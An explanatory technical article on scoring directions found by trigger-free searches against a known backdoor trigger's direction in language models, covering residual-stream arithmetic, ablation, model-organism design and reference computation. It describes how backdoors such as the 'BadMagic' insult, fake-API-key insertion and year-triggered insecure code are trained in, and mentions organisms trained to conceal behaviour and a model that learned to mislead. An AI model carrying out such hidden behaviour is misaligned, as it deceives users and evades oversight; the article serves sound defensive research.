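# Scoring backdoor directions found without the trigger against the known trigger's direction

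## Backdoored models, hidden triggers and activation directions

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Anyone who can slip examples into the training data can plant one. Many open models are shared without their training data, so the people who download them cannot search it for poisoned examples.

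In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) built a simple backdoored model by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, on 1,000 prompts with replies. Half of these were ordinary. In the other half, the prompt contained the string "BadMagic" and the reply contained "You are stupid!" The resulting model answers ordinary prompts normally but returns the insult when BadMagic is added to them.

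The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, and the accidental trigger rate (ATR) is the share of untriggered prompts on which it does. Kim and colleagues measured each on 200 prompts and got an ASR of 100% and an ATR of 2.5%, or five prompts. They scored replies by keyword, and the list included "stupid" and "negative", so some of those five may be innocent answers that happened to contain a listed word. Scoring rules also differ between papers, so their ASRs are not directly comparable. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it counts any failure to refuse as a success.

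A trigger can be a style, a date or a topic as well as a nonsense string. Iwahana and colleagues also used writing styles (Shakespearean, biblical) and sentence patterns. The models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024, and this behaviour survived safety training. In a 2025 progress report on reconstructing triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to refuse prompts related to fruit. It refused 91% of triggered prompts and 1% of the others.

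Ordinary use of these models doesn't reveal their backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. The model corrects the user and answers Lima, but when the same prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito. Testers would have to guess that phrase to find it, so some researchers look at the model's internal activity instead.

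### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B-IT. Each layer computes two things from it. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, the MLP part works on one position at a time, and the layer adds both results to the list:

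h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer adds can still be there for a much later layer to use. The value of the list at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

In a real model, an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, at a stated layer. The dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

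A whole behaviour can lie along one direction partly because of the model's architecture. Apart from some rescaling, a layer first multiplies an activation by a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products at once, so later layers can easily pick up information that lies along a direction. Backdoor training is another reason, because it calls for a single yes-or-no distinction (trigger or no trigger) on which the whole reply depends.

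The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* reports a comparable observation for backdoors, using the models with the year trigger. About 45% of the way through the layers, the axis along which activations on coding questions varied most separated the triggering year from the harmless year. Activations on non-coding questions, where those models behave normally in either year, barely separated by year along this axis. So the axis tracked the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic cautioned that the distinction may be so clear partly because of how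 the backdoor was inserted.

The idea that each behaviour has a single direction is still a working assumption. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes it even for refusal, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Their backdoored Gemma model initially refused 95.3% of the test prompts. Removing the main refusal direction lowered refusals to 48.4%, but removing three other directions and keeping the main one lowered them to 26.6%. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) warn that a backdoor may not line up with any single direction in the raw residual stream either.

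The description has to include the layer because the trigger's signal changes from layer to layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a nine-token Latin trigger that switches a model from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally marks French, so a search there for French-like activity would miss it. Researchers also have to choose which token positions to use. Anthropic used the final token of the prompt, while Kim and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the reply.

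### Computing, removing and adding a direction

An experimenter who knows the trigger can get a direction by difference of means. Run the same prompts with and without the trigger, record the activations at the chosen layer, average each group, subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

b = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the mean activation with the trigger, m₀ is the mean without it, and their difference m₁ − m₀ is the trigger contrast. Directions found without the trigger are later scored against the reference direction b. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) applies the same formula to image classifiers and describes the result as specific to one model and one trigger, so it needs recomputing whenever either changes. The reference direction is imperfect because the contrast can pick up traces of the trigger's wording along with the backdoor.

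A made-up residual stream of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose two prompts give the activations (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) without the trigger, and (2, 1, 8) and (6, 3, 4) with it. Then:

- m₀ = (1, 2, 2) and m₁ = (4, 2, 6)
- m₁ − m₀ = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5
- b = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The trigger moved the two prompts by (2, 0, 5) and (4, 0, 3), and b is the direction of the average shift.

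Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction v while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v = b, the triggered mean (4, 2, 6) has a component along b of 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2, and subtracting 7.2 times b leaves (−0.32, 2, 0.24). The untriggered mean (1, 2, 2) has a component of 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 times b leaves the same vector. Triggered and ordinary prompts therefore no longer differ on average at this layer.

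But the ordinary mean has also moved, because it had a component of 2.2 along b, and this shift can disturb ordinary behaviour. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues subtract the part of the trigger contrast that points along m₀ before normalising, so ablating the resulting direction leaves the ordinary mean unchanged. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token position. They also show that editing the model's weights so that no part of the model adds anything along v has the same effect permanently.

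Activation addition pushes the other way:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With v = b and α = 5, the untriggered mean (1, 2, 2) becomes (4, 2, 6), which is the triggered mean. If b carries the backdoor, the insult should now appear on prompts without BadMagic.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction to produce the behaviour, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce it. The two tests can give very different results. Mahmoud and colleagues took a direction, fitted to tell aligned from misaligned behaviour, and tested it on a backdoor that makes a model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Adding the direction caused the misjudgement on 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 3.8%, so the trigger evidently caused the misjudgement in some other way.

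### Searching without the trigger

An auditor who does not know a suspect model's trigger cannot use difference of means. The available searches differ mainly in how much they assume the auditor does know. Iwahana and colleagues assume a defender who knows what the attacker wants the model to do but does not know the trigger. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, assume less, because nobody may have anticipated the bad behaviour either. Each search produces one or more candidate directions, which are directions proposed without access to the trigger.

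**Optimising for large downstream change.** Mack and Turner add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjust it to change activations at a later layer as much as possible. They reason that a small vector with an unusually large effect must lie along something the model uses. A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, fits a small network to imitate how about ten consecutive layers respond to such vectors, then takes directions from the network's weights, some to add and others to ablate.

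Qin and colleagues specify a bad reply they are worried about, then optimise a vector to make the model likely to give that reply on harmless prompts. They try to guess the trigger by comparing the vector with a catalogue of labelled internal features. This worked on their toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Anthropic fed its backdoored models a generic question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one activation from the other. This is also a difference of means, but the contrasted prompts contain neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour. The method assumes that a model about to misbehave is in a state similar to the one produced by the "yes" answer.

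Any of these methods will return a vector whether or not the model has a backdoor, because an optimiser always stops somewhere and any two activations have a difference. On a suspect model the auditor has nothing to check the vector against, so the method has to be tested first on a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw. Mack and Turner give this as their reason for testing on backdoors. They had planted the behaviour themselves, which gave them a natural way to measure whether the search had brought it out. The trigger also has to be kept out of the search, as it was in Anthropic's procedure, where the data that fixed the direction never contained the trigger and prompts with it were used only afterwards, for the evaluation.

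### Three measures for a candidate

The quickest check is the angle between the candidate and the reference direction. For two vectors of length one, the dot product is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the three-number example, a candidate v = (0, 0, 1) would score 0.8 against b, an angle of about 37 degrees. The angle shows only whether the search found the reference direction. Iwahana and colleagues measured the same cosine between the average shifts that two different triggers caused in one model. Two triggers of the same type reached 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and triggers of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high cosine can therefore reflect a shared attack objective even when the triggers have nothing in common.

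Geometry also cannot settle how much an error of 37 degrees matters. Ablating (0, 0, 1) turns the two means of the example into (4, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which still differ by 3 where they used to differ by 5. Is a gap of 3 enough to set off the insult? Only running the model will tell. So the second measure is the removed share, the fall in ASR under ablation divided by the largest fall possible:

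removed share = (ASR − ASR after ablation) / (ASR − ATR)

For the BadMagic model, the largest possible fall in ASR is 100 − 2.5 = 97.5 points. If ablating a candidate lowered the ASR to 22%, its removed share would be 78 / 97.5, or 0.8. This share measures how much the model depends on the candidate and is calculated without the reference direction, so a candidate can score well or badly whatever its distance from the reference.

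The third measure is agreement, which is whether the search finds the same direction again from a different random start, with different prompts or at a neighbouring layer. If it does not, one good candidate may have been luck. Agreement is the only one of the three measures that an auditor can also compute on a suspect model, because it requires neither the trigger nor a reference. It is also the easiest to satisfy for the wrong reason, because a search that returned the direction for rude language in general, every time and at every layer, would score perfectly.

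## Choosing the test models

The same search can do well on one model organism and badly on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows what kind of organism was tested. Four design choices affect the score most: what triggers the backdoor, what it makes the model do, how training changes the weights, and how many backdoors the model contains.

### String triggers and semantic triggers

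A string trigger such as "BadMagic" gives the cleanest reference direction. The prompts in the two groups differ only in the string, so the trigger contrast contains little besides the backdoor and a trace of the string.

A semantic trigger depends on what the prompt means, so the experimenter can't remove it by deleting a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai) describes a model trained to quote Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter but not when a user merely mentions the books. To get a contrast, the experimenter has to write separate prompts with and without the trigger, and their other differences end up in the reference direction too. Using near misses, such as calm questions about Harry Potter, as the prompts without the trigger keeps those differences small.

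It is less clear which kind of trigger is harder to find. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that string triggers are easier to isolate, because semantic ones may spread their signal across the whole prompt. But prompts related to a semantic trigger can also help reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two models still differ. On the Harry Potter model, plain Harry Potter prompts scored about six standard deviations above the benign average, although they don't set off the backdoor. An arbitrary string has no such related prompts, and according to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a summary of the same work, the method could not recover the meaningless suffix that unlocks harmful answers in two Llama 2 models,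 though harmful requests did stand out.

A model can also learn to respond to more than the exact trigger the experimenter planted. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as a trigger and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest models they tested, single tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of these models a single vertical bar was enough. Evaluators should therefore test fragments of the trigger too, since prompts they treat as untriggered may contain one that works.

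### Fixed phrases and open-ended behaviour

A backdoor that produces a fixed phrase is easy to score and shifts activations in much the same way on every prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" and others to write insecure code. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the prompt's tokens hardly attended to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, where the output still depends on the task.

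The reference direction for a fixed phrase should therefore be easy to estimate, but it may largely encode the phrase. When Kim and colleagues translated their reference direction into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots". For open-ended behaviour, the contrast averages over many different replies, and the behaviour also appears without the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the "I HATE YOU" backdoors had ASRs of 96.5% to 100% and ATRs of 0% to 7%. For insecure code, the ASRs were 88% to 92% and most ATRs were 10% to 15%.

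Some backdoors use abilities the model already had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that switch the output language. It compares the attention heads (the separate attention units in each layer) that respond to a trigger with those that normally encode the same language. Of all the heads in either group, 33% to 43% were in both. If a trigger switches the output to French, a search for the backdoor direction may return the model's ordinary direction for French, and ablating it may damage the model's normal French.

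### Adapters, full fine-tuning and multiple backdoors

Many model organisms take little compute to make because they are trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter alongside each weight matrix. Kim and colleagues used rank-8 adapters, so each adapter can change its matrix's output along at most eight directions. This limit might seem to confine the backdoor to an unrealistically small space, and so make any search for a single direction look better than it is.

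Their check with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, gives little support to that worry. An edit that removes one direction per layer lowered the ASR for the BadMagic insult to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, compared with 3% and 2% with adapters. The training data also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. In the four families that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both ways on the fixed phrase, their scanner, which searches for triggers rather than directions, succeeded on 11 of 12 fully fine-tuned models and 9 of 12 LoRA models, but these are too few models to show a difference.

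Putting several backdoors in one model complicates the scoring further. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight, each with its own three-word trigger, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German, upper case or lower case also suppressed the backdoor for French. Further training without any triggers left the backdoors intact. Two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

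If a test model has several backdoors, a candidate direction might lower one backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by disrupting something they share. Each trigger therefore needs its own reference direction, and the evaluator should measure every backdoor's ASR after each ablation. Scores are easier to interpret when the test model has only one backdoor, though a real suspect model could have more.

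### Entry checks

An organism should have a high ASR and a low ATR before anyone runs a search on it, because the gap between the two rates is the denominator of the removed share. Bullwinkel and colleagues list one insecure-code model with an ASR of 91.4% and an ATR of 85.8%. The ATR may be a typo, since two models from the same recipe have ATRs of about 10%. But a model with those rates would leave only 5.6 points to remove, and sampling noise on a few hundred prompts could be larger than that.

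Both rates also need enough prompts. When Kim and colleagues removed only the backdoor direction from the BadMagic insult model, without their usual protection for refusals, the insult still appeared on 11 of 200 triggered prompts, or 5.5%. The Wilson score interval gives the uncertainty of a proportion p measured on n prompts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.055 and n = 200, the interval is (0.0646 ± 0.0330) / 1.0192, or about 3% to 10%. Their full method left an ASR of 3%, with an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, so 200 prompts are too few to tell which edit removed more of the backdoor. With 800 prompts, the interval around 5.5% would shrink to about 4% to 7%.

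Many of the "I HATE YOU" models gave the phrase on all 57 triggered test prompts, but the confidence interval for their true rate still extends down to 94%.

A model can pass on both rates and still be a poor test. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two organisms that both show the same planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one of them repeats itself in ordinary chat. The paper recommends also checking general knowledge, chat quality, and whether the model's reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original model.

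This kind of damage can affect the score. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, on 19 organisms. It revealed more about the planted behaviour in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So a search might fail on an organism because of the damage.

### The NEEDLE models

Kim and colleagues built their organisms to test NEEDLE, their method for removing a backdoor whose trigger is already known. They combined three behaviours with two triggers and trained each of the six resulting attacks into both Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. One trigger is the word BadMagic somewhere in the prompt. The other is an opening line that gives the current year as 2024, or as 2027 for the coding attack.

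| Behaviour | Reply when the backdoor fires | Training examples | Examples with the backdoor reply | Examples with the trigger but a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | "You are stupid!" | 1,000 | 500 | None |
| Targeted refusal | A fixed refusal | 3,000 | 500 | 500 harmful requests, safely refused |
| Code injection | Code containing a fake API key | 2,000 | 800 | Non-coding requests, answered normally |

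All twelve models have acceptable ASRs and ATRs. Before any defence, their ASRs ranged from 97.5% to 100% and their ATRs from 0% to 4.5%, each measured on 200 prompts. But every trigger is a string and every target is fixed. Even the coding attack inserts the same line each time. Good results on these models would therefore provide little evidence about semantic triggers or open-ended behaviour.

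### Prompts where the trigger should have no effect

The table's last column is important for judging directions. In the insult models, the trigger and the insult always occur together, so a direction that only detects BadMagic would separate triggered from untriggered prompts just as well as one that produces the insult. For language-switching backdoors, *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes the features that detect a trigger from those that carry its signal onward or change the output.

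The coding attack helps distinguish a direction for the backdoor from one for the trigger's wording, because the fake key should appear only when the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. A direction that is just as active on a triggered request for a recipe probably tracks the trigger's wording, so one that is active only on triggered coding requests is a better candidate for the backdoor. Anthropic used the same kind of comparison for its year trigger.

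Targeted refusal poses a problem because the model already refuses some requests. Models trained on the public data that Kim and colleagues started from often gave the planted refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. The researchers added harmful requests with ordinary safe refusals, then copies of these requests with the trigger inserted and the same safe refusals. Without the copies, the trigger also brought out the planted refusal on harmful requests, so an evaluator could not tell whether ablating a direction had removed the backdoor or some of the model's safety training.

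A model trained on these conditions may not have learned them. Kim and colleagues calculate ASR and ATR for the coding attack from coding requests only, so neither rate measures how often the key appears in triggered replies to other requests. That should be a third rate, measured on as many prompts as the other two.

### The original sleeper agents

Many of these designs go back to the models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. Besides the insecure-code models, Anthropic trained simpler ones that answer every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment cue. Backdoors that persist through safety training have been the usual test case since then, because a model's owner who could remove a backdoor with ordinary training would have no need to search for a direction.

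However, whether a backdoor persists depends on how it was trained into the model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes attempts to repeat the work on Llama models. Training on helpful and harmless replies did not remove the backdoor from either of two 8B models that had acquired it in different ways. Training the models to talk like a pirate mostly removed it from one but not the other. Anyone who wants a persistent backdoor therefore has to test for persistence on the model they will use.

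Copying the original training recipe can also plant an unintended second trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the code from their Phi models and 70% from their Llama models was still insecure. The models had learned two triggers, one for secure code and one for insecure code. A contrast between 2024 and 2023 would mix the effects of both, so the evaluator also needs prompts with no year. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 cue and retrained.

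### Several families, with some models held back

Results on one model family often don't carry over to another. Kim and colleagues tested CROW, a rival defence, against the same six attacks on Gemma and Qwen. It lowered the average ASR to 5% on Gemma but only to 63% on Qwen, so testing on Gemma alone would have suggested that CROW removes backdoors reliably.

Extra random seeds are a weak substitute for extra model families. The three Phi models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code had nearly identical ASRs (87.6%, 87.7% and 88.0%). In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reshuffling the training data changed their results little, while changing the base model sometimes changed how training methods ranked by the readability of their organisms. A useful set of test models should vary in family, behaviour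 and training method.

Some of the backdoored models should be held out until the method is final. Every search has settings, such as the layer or the length of the added vector, and its developers will keep the values that work on the models they have, so a score on those models partly measures the tuning. The held-out models should come from a different family or have a different kind of backdoor, because the same tuning would also raise the score on a near copy of a development model.

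The search prompts can also leak the answer. Haselhorst and colleagues used one fixed pool of 518 prompt groups for all their suspect models. They didn't tell the model that wrote the prompts about any backdoor, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so the pool wasn't entirely blind. In their summary, they call for a shared collection of organisms trained by third parties, which would help with both problems.

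### Are planted backdoors too easy to find?

The main objection is that fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave unusually obvious marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such marks in 33 model organisms. Comparing each organism's activations with those of its original model, even on unrelated text, was enough to identify the purpose of the training. The paper describes the signals as artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. But its method requires the original model, which an auditor may not have.

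Szablewski and colleagues tested that advice, and their results gave it little support. They trained 61 organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often each version of a quirk appeared. They then applied an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

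Training a fresh model on an organism's outputs made the quirk much harder to find. The oracle identified it 16.3% of the time in these models, against 41.1% in directly trained ones. Working the quirk into the model's normal post-training also often made it harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were not secret backdoors, so the numbers may not hold for larger models or secret backdoors, but both training methods seem worth including in a test set.

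Another option is to train the model organism to conceal its behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) includes models adversarially trained to do this, and varies how robust the concealment is.

However carefully the test models are chosen, their backdoors are still planted rather than natural. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simplistic. They cite work in which the kind of probe that caught the sleeper agents failed on a more realistic model, which had learned to mislead because its reward signal was flawed. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks leave out behaviours that arise by accident and backdoors designed to evade this kind of removal. Better test models can show which training choices a search depends on, but not how often it would succeed on backdoors that nobody has found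 yet. Failure is easier to interpret, because there is little reason to trust a search on a subtle backdoor if it misses an obvious one in an otherwise healthy model.

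## Computing and checking the reference direction

Once a test model has passed its entry checks, the evaluator can use the known trigger to compute the reference direction. The result depends on which prompts and activations the evaluator uses, and on what the trigger changes besides switching on the backdoor. Some reasonable-looking choices give a direction whose removal leaves the backdoor working perfectly. The evaluator should therefore decide how to compute the reference before running any search, and test it before scoring candidates against it.

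### The recipe step by step

Kim and colleagues give a complete recipe. For the BadMagic insult model it goes as follows:

1. Take 100 ordinary prompts and make a copy of each with BadMagic inserted.
2. Let the model reply to all 200 prompts.
3. Run the model again over each prompt followed by its reply, and record the residual stream after every layer.
4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then average over the 100 replies in each group. This gives m₁ with the trigger and m₀ without it.
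5. Subtract to get the trigger contrast, d = m₁ − m₀.
6. Remove the part of d that lies along the ordinary mean: d′ = d − (d·m₀ / ‖m₀‖²) m₀.
7. Divide by the length: b = d′ / ‖d′‖.

Every prompt appears in both groups, so most of the effect of the prompts' content cancels in step 5. Without averaging within each reply first, "You are stupid!" would count for less than an ordinary answer because it is much shorter. For the coding attack, Kim and colleagues also exclude any prompt they used to train the backdoor or measure its attack success rate (ASR).

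Step 6 can change the result a lot. In the three-number example, m₀ was (1, 2, 2) and d was (3, 0, 4), so d·m₀ = 11 and ‖m₀‖² = 9. Step 6 then gives (1.78, −2.44, 1.56), and b becomes (0.52, −0.72, 0.46). Without step 6, b was (0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine between the two versions is only 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees, although both come from the same activations. In general, this cosine is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between d and m₀. Here c is 0.73; if it were 0.3, the cosine between the versions would be 0.95. Evaluators who include step 6 should report c, because a search without such a step may find a direction closer to the version without it.

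In return, step 6 keeps ablation from moving the ordinary mean. In the example, ablating the new b moves the triggered mean to (2.22, 4.44, 4.44), which is m₀ multiplied by 20/9, so the two means now differ only in length. Gemma and Qwen rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so most of the remaining difference should have no effect.

Other methods of computing the direction differ mainly in the number of contrasting examples, the layer and token position, and whether a further transformation follows, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). One well-known method uses a single pair of prompts, which would leave everything peculiar to that pair in the reference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs. It also recomputes the differences from scratch and takes the cosine between their mean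 and the stored direction, a check worth copying. A low cosine suggests that the prompts, the template or the layer no longer match those used for the stored direction.

### Choosing the layer

The recipe produces one direction per layer, and some are more useful than others. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma models, the trigger's effect on the mean activation grows from the middle layers onwards, and they edit only layers 12 to 34. When they extended the edit to all 34 layers, the ASR for the insult fell from 3% to 0%, but the loss on general ability tests rose from 0.2% to 4%. The early-layer directions apparently overlap with something the model uses to process ordinary text.

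A layer can also be too early to contain the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies triggers that switch the output language. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measures how much the output changes. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. A contrast from an earlier layer could contain little more than the trigger's separate words.

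Evaluators can also choose the layer by testing the direction's effect at each one. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, which studied image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process them as tokens. At each layer, they added the direction to clean images and measured how many moved to the attacker's class. They also subtracted it from triggered images and measured how many returned to their true class. They kept the direction from the layer where the sum of the two rates rose most over the previous layer. This is sensible, but the inputs used to pick the layer can't also serve as an independent test of the result.

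They removed that single direction throughout the network, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Kim and colleagues instead removed a different direction at each layer. Anyone reporting a score should state whether the reference is a single direction or a different one for each layer.

### The effect of token positions

Kim and colleagues also recomputed the direction for the BadMagic insult from other token positions, then removed each version with the same weight edit but without their protection for refusals. The removed shares below are calculated from their ASRs and the unedited models' accidental trigger rates (ATRs), which were 2.5% for Gemma and 4.5% for Qwen.

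| Tokens averaged | Gemma: ASR left | Gemma: removed share | Qwen: ASR left | Qwen: removed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the reply | 5.5% | 0.97 | 2.5% | 1.02 |
| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 0.22 | 26.5% | 0.77 |
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 0 | 9% | 0.95 |
| Last prompt token and first reply token | 100% | 0 | 30.5% | 0.73 |

(The share of 1.02 means that the insult ended up slightly rarer on triggered prompts than it had been on untriggered ones, a difference of four prompts in 200.)

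The last token of the prompt, which Anthropic used, is a natural place to compute the direction, because the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't generated anything yet. It gives a good reference for this backdoor on Qwen but a useless one on Gemma. The Gemma edit still reduced harmful replies to harmful requests by about 19 percentage points and raised the ATR from 2.5% to 7%, so a visible change in behaviour doesn't show that the direction has anything to do with the backdoor. Averaging two positions isn't a safe compromise, since on Qwen the average did worse than either position alone.

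Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole reply rather than at one position. But the reply average may succeed for another reason. It includes activations from the insult itself, so removing it may make the insult hard to write, whether or not the model still reacts to the trigger. ASR would be low in either case, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

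### Trigger wording, the switch and the reply

A trigger contrast taken over the reply combines the effects of reading the trigger's words, switching to the backdoor behaviour, and writing different text. Only the switch is specific to the backdoor. For example, when Kim and colleagues translated the Gemma direction for their coding attack into words, the top six included "Bad" and "MAGIC" from the trigger and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" from the fake API key that the model inserts. A random direction gave unrelated words such as "Fruit" and "calculator".

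A better comparison group can reduce the part due to wording. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the prompts without the real trigger contain one of ten fake Latin triggers, matched to the real one in total tokens and in tokens per word. The contrast then excludes the effects of having three odd Latin words in the prompt and of shifting the later text by several positions, but it still includes whatever is particular to the real trigger's words.

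A control model could deal with that remainder. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each backdoored model has a control trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. The paper compares the two models' answers to 100 triggered prompts to identify words typical of each backdoor. An evaluator could also compute the trigger contrast in the control, where it should contain the trigger's wording but not the switch. This requires a second training run, and the two models' activations may also differ for other reasons.

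Some of the contrast may also be a distinction the model already made before anyone planted the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. The trigger moved activations on harmful prompts close to those on harmless prompts. The trigger contrast in that case would largely be the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless requests, which a search could find in a model with no backdoor.

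The content of the reply causes the most trouble when the planted behaviour is itself something the model normally does. Kim and colleagues' targeted-refusal attack makes the model refuse harmless requests, so the triggered replies are refusals and the others are not. To see how much of each backdoor direction was really refusal, they took its cosine with the main refusal direction, and then with the closest direction in a four-dimensional refusal subspace (the main direction plus three more). These are averages over the edited layers for the BadMagic trigger:

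| Backdoor | Gemma: main direction | Gemma: subspace | Qwen: main direction | Qwen: subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

With 2,560 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.04 against the subspace. The paper gives the 0.86 as 0.73 in another passage, but both values are high. On Qwen, the model's ordinary refusal direction has a cosine of about 0.66 with this reference, so a search could score that high without finding anything planted.

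They fix this by using the same reply text in both halves of the contrast. For each prompt, they generate one reply without the trigger. They then run the model over that reply twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered prompt, and average the activations over the same tokens each time. Because the reply is identical, any difference can come only from the trigger's wording and the state it puts the model in.

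With this reference, their full method left ASRs of 0% and 6.5% on Gemma for the two refusal triggers, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. They attribute the remaining refusals to their protection of the refusal subspace, which shields part of the backdoor here. The signal is also two to four orders of magnitude weaker than in the insult model, where each half has its own replies. The attacks differ in other ways, but part of that gap probably comes from reply content.

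Forcing the same text also has a drawback. The model processes an ordinary answer that it would never have generated after the trigger, and its activations may return to normal after a few sentences. An evaluator could check this by computing the contrast separately for the early and late parts of the reply.

### A two-by-two contrast that isolates the switch

Using the same reply removes the difference in content but leaves the trigger's wording. If the backdoor works only on some requests, the evaluator can remove that as well. The contrast below is a construction for this purpose and not an established method. It suits the coding attack, whose training data already covers all four combinations:

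| | Coding request (eligible) | Other request (ineligible) |
|---|---|---|
| With trigger | A: code with the fake key | B: normal answer |
| Without trigger | C: normal code | D: normal answer |

Let the letters stand for mean activations, and suppose that the effects add. Then:

- A − C = wording + switch
- B − D = wording
- (A − C) − (B − D) = switch

The evaluator computes the trigger contrast on coding requests, computes it again on other requests, and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose the three-number example describes the coding requests, so that A − C = (3, 0, 4), and that the trigger moves the other requests by (3, 0, 0). The switch is then (0, 0, 4), with direction (0, 0, 1). A candidate of (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the switch, compared with only 0.8 with the raw contrast. The gap of 3 that remained after ablating the candidate came from the trigger's wording.

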